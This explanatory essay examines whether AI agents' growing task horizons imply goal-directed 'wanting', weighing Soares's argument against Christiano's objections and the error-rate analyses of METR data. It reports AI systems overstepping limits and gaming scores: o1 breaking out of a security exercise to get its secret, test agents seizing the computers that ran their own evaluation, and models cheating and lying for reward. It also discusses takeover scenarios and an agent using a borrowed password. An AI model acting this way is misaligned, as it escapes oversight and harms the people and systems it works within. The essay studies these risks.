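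About a year later, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, reviewed Soares's post and accepted its main argument, though he voted against including it in a collection of the year's best. He described a "duality" in which investors complain that AI cannot yet run a company, while people worried about safety are relieved that it does not doggedly pursue long-term goals. In his view, both groups have noticed the same thing. He also described finding unconventional solutions and reward hacking as the same ability, labeled differently depending on whether the observer approves.

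But Byrnes wrote that "nothing in this post proves that we're doomed", and he listed three ways to avoid that outcome. An AI might want to finish a long task but care more about acting with integrity when the two conflict. Developers might make an AI want to finish the task in a way that never makes betraying people attractive to it, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people could keep humans in the loop and decline to build AIs that accomplish long-term goals autonomously. Byrnes thought all three faced plenty of challenges, and he criticised Soares for discussing none of them. A narrow research assistant would be an example of the third.

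### How training could reward tenacity

The argument so far concerns what a successful system has to be like. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add an account of how training might produce one. Their example is an incident with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In a security exercise, OpenAI asked the model to break into a program and retrieve a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found an opening in the system running the exercise, started the program itself and had it print the secret. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that OpenAI had not trained o1 to be a hacker, and say that training on puzzles in general was enough to make it "driven".

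In reinforcement learning, the target varies between training tasks. An agent might have to repair a program in one and solve an equation in another. Agents that give up early score poorly on nearly all of them, so training rewards persistence more consistently than it rewards pursuing any particular target.

Persistence also matters more on longer tasks. Suppose training raises an agent's chance of getting past an obstacle from 90% to 99%. On a task with one such obstacle, its success rate rises by the same amount. On a task with ten in a row, its success rate rises from 35% to 90%. Training on long tasks would therefore select for tenacity much more strongly than training on short ones. But the calculation would be the same if the agent had simply learned to make fewer mistakes, so success on long tasks does not prove that training has made an agent more tenacious.

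Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that tenacity helps "even when the target is not quite right". Prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who lay around looking at the water, though neither group was trying to leave more descendants. By analogy, training could make an AI tenacious well before it gave the AI the right target. They expect the effect to grow stronger because the AI industry will not stop on its own.

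*The behavioral selection model*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives a more neutral way to assess this. It includes a diagram of causes and effects for a coding agent in reinforcement learning. The agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second model that grades its work. To predict how strongly training favours a pattern of thought, you work out which actions that pattern would choose, then use the diagram to see how those actions affect selection.

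Training on long tasks rewards an agent for retrying until the tests pass. But the agent might retry because it has come to care about passing tests, or because the user asked for working code, in which case it would stop if the user said so. If nobody interrupts the agent during training, both motives lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so something other than the reward would have to determine which one the agent learns. There is therefore a good argument that long tasks select for persistence, but a much weaker one that they select for persistence toward a standing goal.

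### What the view implies for research assistants

Experiments on an unsolved problem can fail for reasons nobody foresaw, and a result can change the question. If Soares's premises are right, an agent that gets through months of such work without help must have repeatedly returned to its target, so it wants something in his sense. The people directing it could still limit its tools and its access to the outside world, but they could not prescribe its steps because nobody knew them in advance.

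Yudkowsky and Soares apply their view to research assistants in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe OpenAI's Superalignment programme as an attempt to have AI do "our alignment homework", and say Anthropic now seems to make the same idea central to its strategy. They argue that solving alignment requires a far better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it, and that human scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. They conclude that an AI able to solve alignment would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive".

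In 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu counted on people being able to check the results. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject this idea, arguing that alignment researchers have not shown that they can tell good plans from bad ones, even when every plan comes from a human, nobody is trying to deceive them and they have years to think. Even if developers noticed flaws, they could keep rejecting plans until the AI produced one too complicated for them to fault, and that plan might still be flawed. If they were very lucky, they might catch the AI thinking about which parts of its plan its operators were least likely to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a company would respond to such a warning by training the AI not to voice those thoughts.

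The two sides mean different things by alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares mean finding a solution that would hold for superintelligence. The 2022 proposal was for a more modest system, of roughly human ability, that would help with the next step while people reviewed its work. An agent that spends three days finding out why a training run failed does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares's description, and they need not think it dangerous. They would say that no amount of such help adds up to the solution. If so, any assistant able to do the decisive work would not be narrow enough to trust.

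Task horizons can't show whether this view is right, because METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. Soares once suggested a different test. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or leave out everything the alignment community has written, and then ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with ideas such as having the machine work out what people would want, instead of specifying good values directly. The test would measure original insight rather than the length of the tasks a model can finish.

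### Whether "correlates" becomes "requires"

In his title, Soares claims only a correlation, and in places he writes "probably" or "pretty likely". But elsewhere in the post he writes more strongly that to imagine an AI succeeding at long tasks without wanting more is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another page of the supplement, he and Yudkowsky say more mildly that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to" make them want things.

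According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's overall case needs more than a tendency. It needs the unstated premise that nobody can soon build an AI smarter than humans without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer says the book argues at length for its three explicit premises but barely for this one. The premise would rule out, for example, a system that was superhumanly good at answering questions honestly and did nothing else.

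The strength of the link depends on what "wanting" means. In Soares's behaviourist sense, the claim that finishing long tasks requires wanting is almost true by definition. But an agent that persistently pursues an assigned goal for three days and then drops it also meets that definition, and people directing a narrow assistant might be glad to have it. If wanting means having a standing goal, the premises don't establish even a correlation, and the case rests on training and on the comparison with evolution. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher, and his objections to the post centred on this ambiguity.

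The premises also don't specify who steers the work back to the target after an obstacle. If a scientist reads the results every evening and decides what the assistant should do next, the two of them overcome the obstacles together, and the assistant itself may have little tendency to pursue goals.

Another commenter asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish the theory from others, and offered some in return. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. If so, he was 85% confident that systems about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. A defender of the post answered that what counts as tool-like was almost the whole disagreement, and that defining it precisely would take substantial scientific progress. That reply is reasonable, but Soares's side has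 the same difficulty, because nobody can check whether wanting has grown along with task horizons without some way to measure it.

### Design and proof

Soares is mostly thinking of tasks that involve acting in a changing world. One commenter accepted his argument for planning tasks, where a system must respond to surprises and correct course, but was unsure about design tasks, such as designing a rocket or a tiny automated factory. An AI might produce a design in one pass, much as a language model answers a question. Human engineers would review it, perhaps build a prototype, discover what their specification had left out, and ask again with a better one. The engineers would then do all the course correction. The commenter saw some risk that this process would favour designs that looked right to the engineers but weren't, but no strong pressure toward them.

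Based on discussions from 2021, the same commenter thought Yudkowsky would probably respond that good engineers try an idea, see how it fails and try another, whether in a workshop or in their heads. On this view, the process has the same structure as pursuing a plan despite repeated obstacles. An AI that could do superhuman engineering without it is implausible, or at least would not be the first kind that people built. The commenter was not fully persuaded, because a large enough network might learn to do intuitively what people can do only through slow deliberation.

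In a separate exchange about a hypothetical "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, one person thought it could design a fusion power plant and explain how to manage the project without wanting anything. Another replied that to design the plant well, the oracle would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans as well as an agent could, or better, because it would never see what actually happened. It might do much the same thinking as an agent inside a simulation. The second person concluded that behaviourist wanting is not quite the right property to worry about, because it depends on how people connect an AI to the world and not on how the AI thinks.

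Models since o1 have mostly developed as Yudkowsky expected. They write long working notes in which they try an approach, find the fault and start again. A model that abandons a failed step in a proof and looks for another keeps returning to the theorem, so Soares's argument applies to it. But it pursues a proof only in the way a chess program pursues checkmate. Its obstacles are all mathematical, so the work gives it no practice at getting around a missing permission or a person's refusal.

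Alignment research includes both kinds of work. An agent that runs experiments for days on shared computers will meet the kinds of obstacles Soares describes, and his premises fully apply to it. Theoretical work is closer to the chess case. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the decisive advance is a deeper understanding of intelligence, much of which could be theoretical, so the argument from obstacles gives weaker support for their conclusion about the research they consider most important. That conclusion depends mainly on how intelligent they think an AI would have to be to do the research.

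## The view that goals can stay with the user however long the task

Soares assumes that whatever works out how to get past each obstacle also has the goal. Paul Christiano disagreed in his replies under the post. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, and helped invent the method of training language models on human judgements. He argued that a model can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X or anything else. You can test this by asking the same model about Y. If it uses the same skill to serve Y and shows no remaining tendency towards X, then the goal came only from the question.

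### Asking again at every step

The simplest way to complete a long task with such a model is to query it repeatedly. Suppose a scientist wants to know why a training method fails on large models, and the scaffold stores that question in a file. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the question and the results so far, and asks what to do next. The model suggests an experiment and the scaffold runs it. If the experiment crashes, the next request includes the crash report, and the model suggests a repair. After 500 requests, the system might have overcome dozens of obstacles and finished a project that would take a person two weeks. It stays on the question because the scaffold repeats it in every request. If the scientist changes the question in the file partway through, the model's next answer will address the new question.

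Soares used biology experiments as an example to show that nobody can write a whole plan in advance. One commenter replied that people can instead ask for the best action at each point, and that asking many times as results come in need not be very different from asking once. The example leaves open whether the reasoner carries an aim from one answer to the next.

Soares had considered this arrangement in the same comment, and thought it no safer. He thought calling a question-answering AI an "oracle" gives false comfort if it can only take in each new observation and name the next action, and people cannot tell what that action is for. The arrangement's safety therefore depends a lot on whether people can understand the individual steps. A suggestion to repeat a run with half the learning rate is easy to assess, but Christiano himself expects assessing steps to become harder. According to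 BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he predicted in October 2026 that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, and would have to rely on AI to review other AI.

Some commenters compared the arrangement to a company, which can pursue a ten-year plan even though many of its employees think no further than the current week. Others objected that the employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Both points seem correct. A company can have a long-term aim that the people doing most of the work don't share, but those people have aims of their own, and someone who mainly wants the boss's approval may hide bad news.

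Another commenter suggested distinguishing a model from the system that contains it. A calculator is still a calculator inside a trading system that ruthlessly pursues profit. Similarly, a language model with no preferences about the world could be part of an agent that pursues a goal very hard. The commenter pointed out that the whole agent could still be dangerous, because people would keep improving its ability to remove obstacles, but expected developers to have attractive alternatives to continuing that work.

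### Two senses of "want"

Christiano's main charge was that Soares used one word for two things. He accused the argument of a "sleight of hand", and reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. A system that completes a long task wanted to complete it.
2. A system that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures that stand in its way.
3. So a system that completes long tasks will undermine tests and safety measures.

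The first line is true by definition in Soares's behaviourist sense, even of the scaffold that sends a model 500 questions, if we count the scaffold, the model and the file as one system. But that sense doesn't support the second line. If a system pursues X only because the prompt says to, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt. They can tell it to pursue X without touching the safety tests, or to stop. The second line applies only to a system whose target stays the same when people try to change it.

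To get from one sense to the other, Soares would have to show that training for long tasks tends to give an AI a goal that persists when its instructions change, and that an AI skilled at overcoming ordinary obstacles can also get around the people in charge. One commenter argued for the second point on the grounds that an AI able to speed up research tenfold on its own would have to cope with every sort of real-world obstacle, so it could also cope with restrictions that people placed on it. The commenter only partly believed this, and thought it applied badly to language models, which seemed more like a medium in which agents can appear than like agents themselves. The argument also shows only that such an AI could get around restrictions, which tells us little about whether it would.

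Soares's defenders had a fair answer to part of this. Christiano had asked whether a system could plan for X without wanting X, and one defender pointed out that Soares already agreed it could. Soares claimed that the system would have to want something, and that it was unlikely to want to "answer the question". Another participant replied that a system might explain how to solve a problem, and overcome difficulties in explaining it, without trying to solve the problem itself. Such a system does want something in Soares's sense, but its goal is to produce an explanation, which it achieves as soon as it finishes writing.

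### Whether people can see and control the goal

The longest exchange was with a participant whom others in the thread call Daniel K. He agreed that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to notice and control what an AI wants, but he did not want to include that inability in the definition of wanting. He proposed first settling whether the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting, and then asking separately how visible and controllable the wants would be. He noted that Soares's title mentioned only wanting, not whether the wanting was hidden or uncontrollable.

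Christiano answered that on this definition the language models of 2023 already wanted things. When asked to achieve a goal, they suggested ways around obstacles that came up, so he could not see what Soares meant by saying that AI did not seem to want much. He thought people who said this about language models meant that the models had no preferences about their own training and none that stayed coherent over time. A reply in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* agreed that suitably prompted and trained models did want things, especially inside a scaffold, and said that wanting came in degrees.

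The two sides therefore disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. One participant said that a better post would have argued that language-model agents already want things, that people will deploy more of them, and that more competent agents would be scarier if their aims conflicted with ours. Daniel K. said he had been making almost exactly this case to people. By then the two sides were arguing about who chooses the goal and who can see it.

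A commenter named Ryan gave the clearest reasons to think that AI could do long tasks while the goals stayed with the user. Human engineers wrote the prompts and scaffolds of 2023 and understood why they worked. They could also read an agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought. An agent might therefore reach a distant objective even though the model, the part nobody understood, had no long-term aim. Ryan compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting the work. Daniel K. replied that he and Soares would both be fairly optimistic if AI thoughts stayed visible up to human level and beyond, but he was researching what would happen once models could disguise them.

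Ryan cautioned that the arrangement would stop being safe if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's ability came from that, rather than from imitating people or from processes designed by engineers. Another commenter thought this was likely because the gains would tempt everyone. Developers have since moved a long way in that direction, so the 2023 version of this case needs new evidence before it can be applied to the research agents of 2026. The logical point about the two senses of "want" still applies, because it doesn't depend on how developers train the models.

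### A prediction about goals that cross situations

A commenter made this view testable by forecasting that AI would write novels by the end of 2025. The forecast was one example of a broader prediction that AIs would do long tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". An agent could, in other words, finish a long project without any aim that also appears in its other work. The commenter expected most agency to come from the scaffold, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out, write up what went wrong and repeat.

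For this prediction to hold, agents have to finish long projects and then behave as though the projects had never happened. A scientist could stop an agent on the third day of a project, give it an unrelated task and check whether it still does anything to advance the first project. She could also change the goal halfway through and see whether the agent follows the change completely. If the scaffold supplies the agency, most of the persistence should disappear when she removes the planning loop.

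Evidence against this view would be an aim that nobody assigned and that keeps appearing in the same form under different instructions and scaffolds. An agent that kept working towards a cancelled goal would also count. One shocking act in the middle of a task would not be enough, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned work might have no other goal.

Soares's defender had objected that nobody knew how to define "tool-like". The forecaster offered to let people judge a bet, or to ask randomly chosen alignment researchers to rate how strongly a given system seemed to want things, though such a poll would measure impressions. A different commenter came closer to a definition, proposing that a system is tool-like if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of containing a powerful optimiser that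 resists correction. The commenter thought that most language models fit this description after their initial training on text, but that agents trained by reinforcement on rare or distant rewards do not.

The forecast about novels is a poor test so far. In late November 2026, almost a year after the deadline, thezvi still called AI writing remarkably bad in his weekly newsletter. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, found it very hard to get good prose from the models, although the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks praised the writing of Google's newest one. None of them had run the blind comparison with ordinary bookshop novels that the forecast called for. If the models fell short, the second half of the forecast, that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could write such novels, cannot be tested yet. Software is a better test of the broader prediction, because AI systems did take on long tasks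 there. The expectation about scaffolds looks weaker than it did, since developers now train much of the persistence into the model, but that alone does not show that a model carries any aim from one task to another.

### Reward instead of task length

Christiano conceded to Soares that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he gave a different reason. He wrote that a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want the reward, something that consistently goes along with reward, or something that earning reward consistently helps it to get. A coding agent, for example, might come to care about its score. It might care about making users happy, because happy users and high scores went together in training. Or it might have some further aim that it can pursue only if it first scores well enough for people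 to deploy it.

Christiano considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's version. He expected the tendency to grow as models became more competent, but saw no special connection with long tasks, and thought each newly trained language model would provide some evidence about it. Daniel K. thought this sounded like a stronger form of Soares's position. Christiano disagreed, because he saw no compelling argument for the part about long tasks, and said the intuitions behind it seemed to be "faring badly".

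If Soares is right, models should act more as if they want things as their task horizons grow, however they reached those horizons. If Christiano is right, this behavior should depend on how intensively and broadly developers train models for reward. A model could then pursue high scores even on ten-minute tasks, while one that reached a long horizon mainly through scaffolding might show very little of this behavior. Task horizons and the use of reinforcement learning have grown together since 2023, so the general trend fits both accounts. Testing which is right would require comparing models that differ in one but not the other.

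Christiano's account also creates a problem for his own test. An agent whose goal is a high score will switch from X to Y when the prompt changes, because the score now depends on Y, so it behaves just like an agent that takes its goal from the user. The difference appears only when the best-scoring action isn't what the user meant, as in reward hacking. The goal of a high score is also hard to classify as either assigned or standing. Each particular score matters only until its task ends, but the agent seeks a high score in every task, and no user assigned it that goal.

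### What Christiano said in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano presented much the same account with far more alarm in three public talks in Toronto, the Hinton Lectures. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his argument that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel something similar the same month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that, by default, models will want high scores in training and will carry that over into the real world.

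Christiano's risk estimates have changed a lot. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and described the figures as personal judgements. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. Three years earlier, he had told Patel that very powerful AI had only a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. Christiano says the most obvious mistake in his old forecasts was expecting slower progress.

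He changed his mind mostly because of AI's growing abilities. In the second lecture he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. A year before, AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and now they do about 40%. He also thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous ten years. Neither observation is direct evidence about whether a system that does such work has aims of its own.

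What Christiano emphasizes about control has clearly changed. In 2023 he stressed that people can alter what a prompted model wants by altering the prompt. In October 2026 he told BetaKit that "we are not very good at directing the AI systems we create". The statements are compatible, because the first was about a model that wants things only in the prompted sense. Christiano had already said that training for reward could produce something else, and he now treats that as a present problem. He sometimes even sounds like Soares, as when he describes billions of AI systems, perhaps four years away, that relentlessly pursue their goals, in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But he still attributes this to training for high scores and has not adopted the argument from long tasks.

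In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If he is right, they were extremely persistent about a score but lacked the wider goals that would make a takeover worth attempting. thezvi similarly suggests that an AI might seize control of its grading, collect its reward and lose interest in the computers. Christiano worries that with much stronger systems, even an incident of this kind could be hard to recover from.

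He has not given up on research assistants. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. This is close to OpenAI's 2022 proposal, but leaves people much less time to review the work.

### Why an assigned goal would stay within its limits

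A research agent that fit Christiano's more hopeful picture would take its goal from the scientist, follow every change she makes and keep nothing afterwards. She would still need a reason to expect it to respect limits she never wrote down.

A researcher who asks an agent why a training method fails also wants it not to take computing time from a colleague, delete anyone's data or use a password that somebody left in a shared folder. These limits may never come up in a ten-minute task. Over three days, the agent could run out of computing time on the first evening and find the password on the second. Using the password would then be the quickest way to reach the goal she set, and it does not help her much that the agent will drop that goal when the task ends.

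Small failure rates also matter more as projects get longer. If an agent makes an acceptable choice 999 times out of 1,000 when its instructions don't settle the matter, and a project contains 100 such choices, it will overstep at least once in about one project in ten. (This treats the choices as independent. An agent that has learned to ignore a certain kind of limit would do much worse.)

She could write her limits into the prompt, which is the kind of control Christiano described in 2023. But Soares's point about obstacles applies here too. If nobody can list a long project's problems in advance, she can't list all the wrong ways to solve them either. Even an agent that obeyed the prompt perfectly would still have to work out for itself what else she would have forbidden, and care about that as much as about the result.

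Training could provide it if the people or programs grading the agent's work can see how it got its results and mark down methods a user would object to. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. If graders see only the result, an agent that borrowed the password scores the same as one that stopped to ask, or higher if asking delayed the work by a day.

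## The view that longer horizons show fewer errors, not more agency

Soares and Christiano disagree about where an agent's goal comes from. A third view explains longer task horizons without referring to goals. A long task is a series of short ones, and a mistake in any of them may ruin the whole task. Newer models make fewer mistakes at each step, so they get further before they fail. If that is the full explanation, a model can go from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour tasks without gaining a new kind of ability.

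### A constant rate of failure

The simplest mathematical version of this view comes from Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Like METR, he measured task length by the time a person would need.

If the agent gets through each hour's worth of work with probability q, it gets through t hours with probability q^t. At the 50% horizon h, this probability is one half, so q = 2^(−1/h). Substituting for q gives

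success rate at length t = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

For a horizon h of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a success rate of 63% on eight-hour tasks and 10% on 40-hour tasks. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h, which is 3.9 hours. The 99% horizon is about h/70, or ten minutes.

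A single number, the failure rate, therefore describes each agent, and agents improve as it falls. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, which implies an 18% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. For a 12-hour horizon, the chance is about 0.1%. The model also explains why METR found that 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

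Ord thought the good fit suggested that tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If he was right, horizons had been growing for years in agents that seldom recovered from their mistakes, which poses a difficulty for Soares's view.

### How small gains in accuracy add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same relationship in steps instead of minutes. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

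H = ln s / ln p

This assumes that p stays the same throughout, that each step is independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects itself. For a 50% success rate, the results are:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Once accuracy is high, halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete before making an error. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes that run ten times longer but adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. Horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests barely change.

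Sinha and colleagues also designed an experiment that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones from the same family, although all of them had the knowledge they needed.

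A second test measured how many of these additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Adding up a list involves no initiative and no obstacles, so these differences are hard to attribute to agency. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their experiment shows that reliability alone can greatly lengthen a run, but not how much of METR's trend reliability explains.

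### Testing the constant rate

Ord's formula predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came reasonably close. Ord used early figures of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's later figures of about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 27 and 289 minutes give a ratio of 0.09, far below the ratio Ord's formula predicts. The table compares the formula's predictions from the 289-minute horizon with the logistic curve METR fitted.

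| Claude Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 93 min | 27 min |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 32% | 43% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 0.3% | 22% |

The formula overestimates the agent's success on short tasks and greatly underestimates it on long ones. METR noted the same pattern in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, and METR attributed its long 50% horizon to unusual success on the longer tasks.

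However, the ratio is sensitive to the choice of curve. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, and the ratio would be 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. METR does not report that both apply to Opus 4.5, but because they might, the ratio alone cannot refute the constant rate.

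### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. This Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machine parts wear out, is

success rate at length t = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long an agent typically lasts, and the shape κ determines whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. If κ is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, failure becomes less likely the longer the agent has lasted.

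Every model had a κ below 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. More capable models had much longer scales, but κ was not clearly related to capability. Hamilton concluded that newer models make fewer errors but don't become more reliable over the course of a task in the way people do.

This evidence persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He noted that progress had come from changes in λ, which reduce the failure rate by the same factor throughout a task. That still favours the third view, because if models had been acquiring a humanlike ability to recover from mistakes, we might expect κ to have fallen towards the human value, and it had not.

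Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to the human value, because that would explain the gap between its two horizons (on a Weibull curve, a ratio of 0.09 requires a κ of about 0.48). He was puzzled when Hamilton's updated fit gave it much the same κ as other models, and suspected that there was too little data on any single model. Hamilton's curve also fitted no better overall than METR's, and the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about twenty.

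A κ below 1 could also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within every task. Its overall 80% horizon is 41 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, and by ten hours almost all of the successes come from the easy ones. The combined curve therefore flattens even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a task.

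Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any logistic horizon curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so its results do not rule out Ord's original idea for individual tasks. They rule out only the further assumption that tasks of equal length are equally hard. The same curve could also come from tasks in which failure becomes more likely as the work goes on.

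### What repeated attempts add

To separate these possibilities, Zhao used METR's repeated attempts at each task. If a task has a constant failure rate, passing it twice in a row is exactly as hard as passing a similar task of twice the length once, because the total amount of work is the same. This holds on average for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. The horizon for two successes in a row should therefore be half the ordinary one. A smaller reduction would suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, and a larger one that it falls.

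Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría made a similar comparison with four attempts. If the failure rate were constant, the horizon for four straight successes would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Averaged across models, it was only about 2.3 times shorter on METR's original tasks and 2.4 times shorter on the revised ones.

Zhao's own analysis found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. The rate appeared to rise for the five strongest models in the original data, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches to exclude faults that attempts in the same batch might share. The revised data are less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way showed a rise, but the effect disappeared for all ten strong models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

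These results depend on assumptions that researchers cannot check with METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also points out a second interpretation, that the failure rate might be steady while a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs for it. To decide between the two, researchers would have to give agents shorter and longer versions of the same task, which METR has not done.

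Whichever is right, METR's data give little support to the idea that agents settle into a task and become safer to leave alone. They also show that failures are not independent, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggested. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Agents therefore often fail because they cannot do something the task requires, rather than because of a random slip.

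The third view is incomplete if horizons grew partly because models learned to do kinds of work they had always failed at. In that case, "fewer errors at each step" describes the result but omits what the models learned. Still, knowing how to reverse-engineer a program is expertise, and a model can have expertise without having goals of its own.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Failures within a single run can also depend on one another. In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at each turn declined as the run went on. To test whether the longer conversation record alone explained the decline, they rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

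The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. Accuracy fell as the record contained more errors, including for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them.

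Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have made them aim to get the task right instead of continuing the text, which Soares's supporters could take as a sign of goal pursuit. But the software also removed each turn's reasoning from the record, and the models' later reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have simply ignored old mistakes rather than noticed and repaired them.

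For models without such training, shortening the record to the last few turns helped considerably, because the model saw fewer of its own errors. This changes the scaffold and gives the model no new ability. It works only when earlier turns don't matter, which is rare in research. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, and the reasoning models sometimes made new errors while checking.

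Something similar probably happens in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another team's annotated failures on three agent tests, looking for agents that repeated their own mistakes until the attempt failed. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text). They admit that deciding which steps were wrong was subjective.

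### What METR saw in the transcripts

The formulas work backwards from success rates. METR also draws on what agents did during their runs to explain the growth, which it attributes partly to better adaptation to mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* classifies a random sample of failed runs from two models, a 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 from 2024.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
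|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
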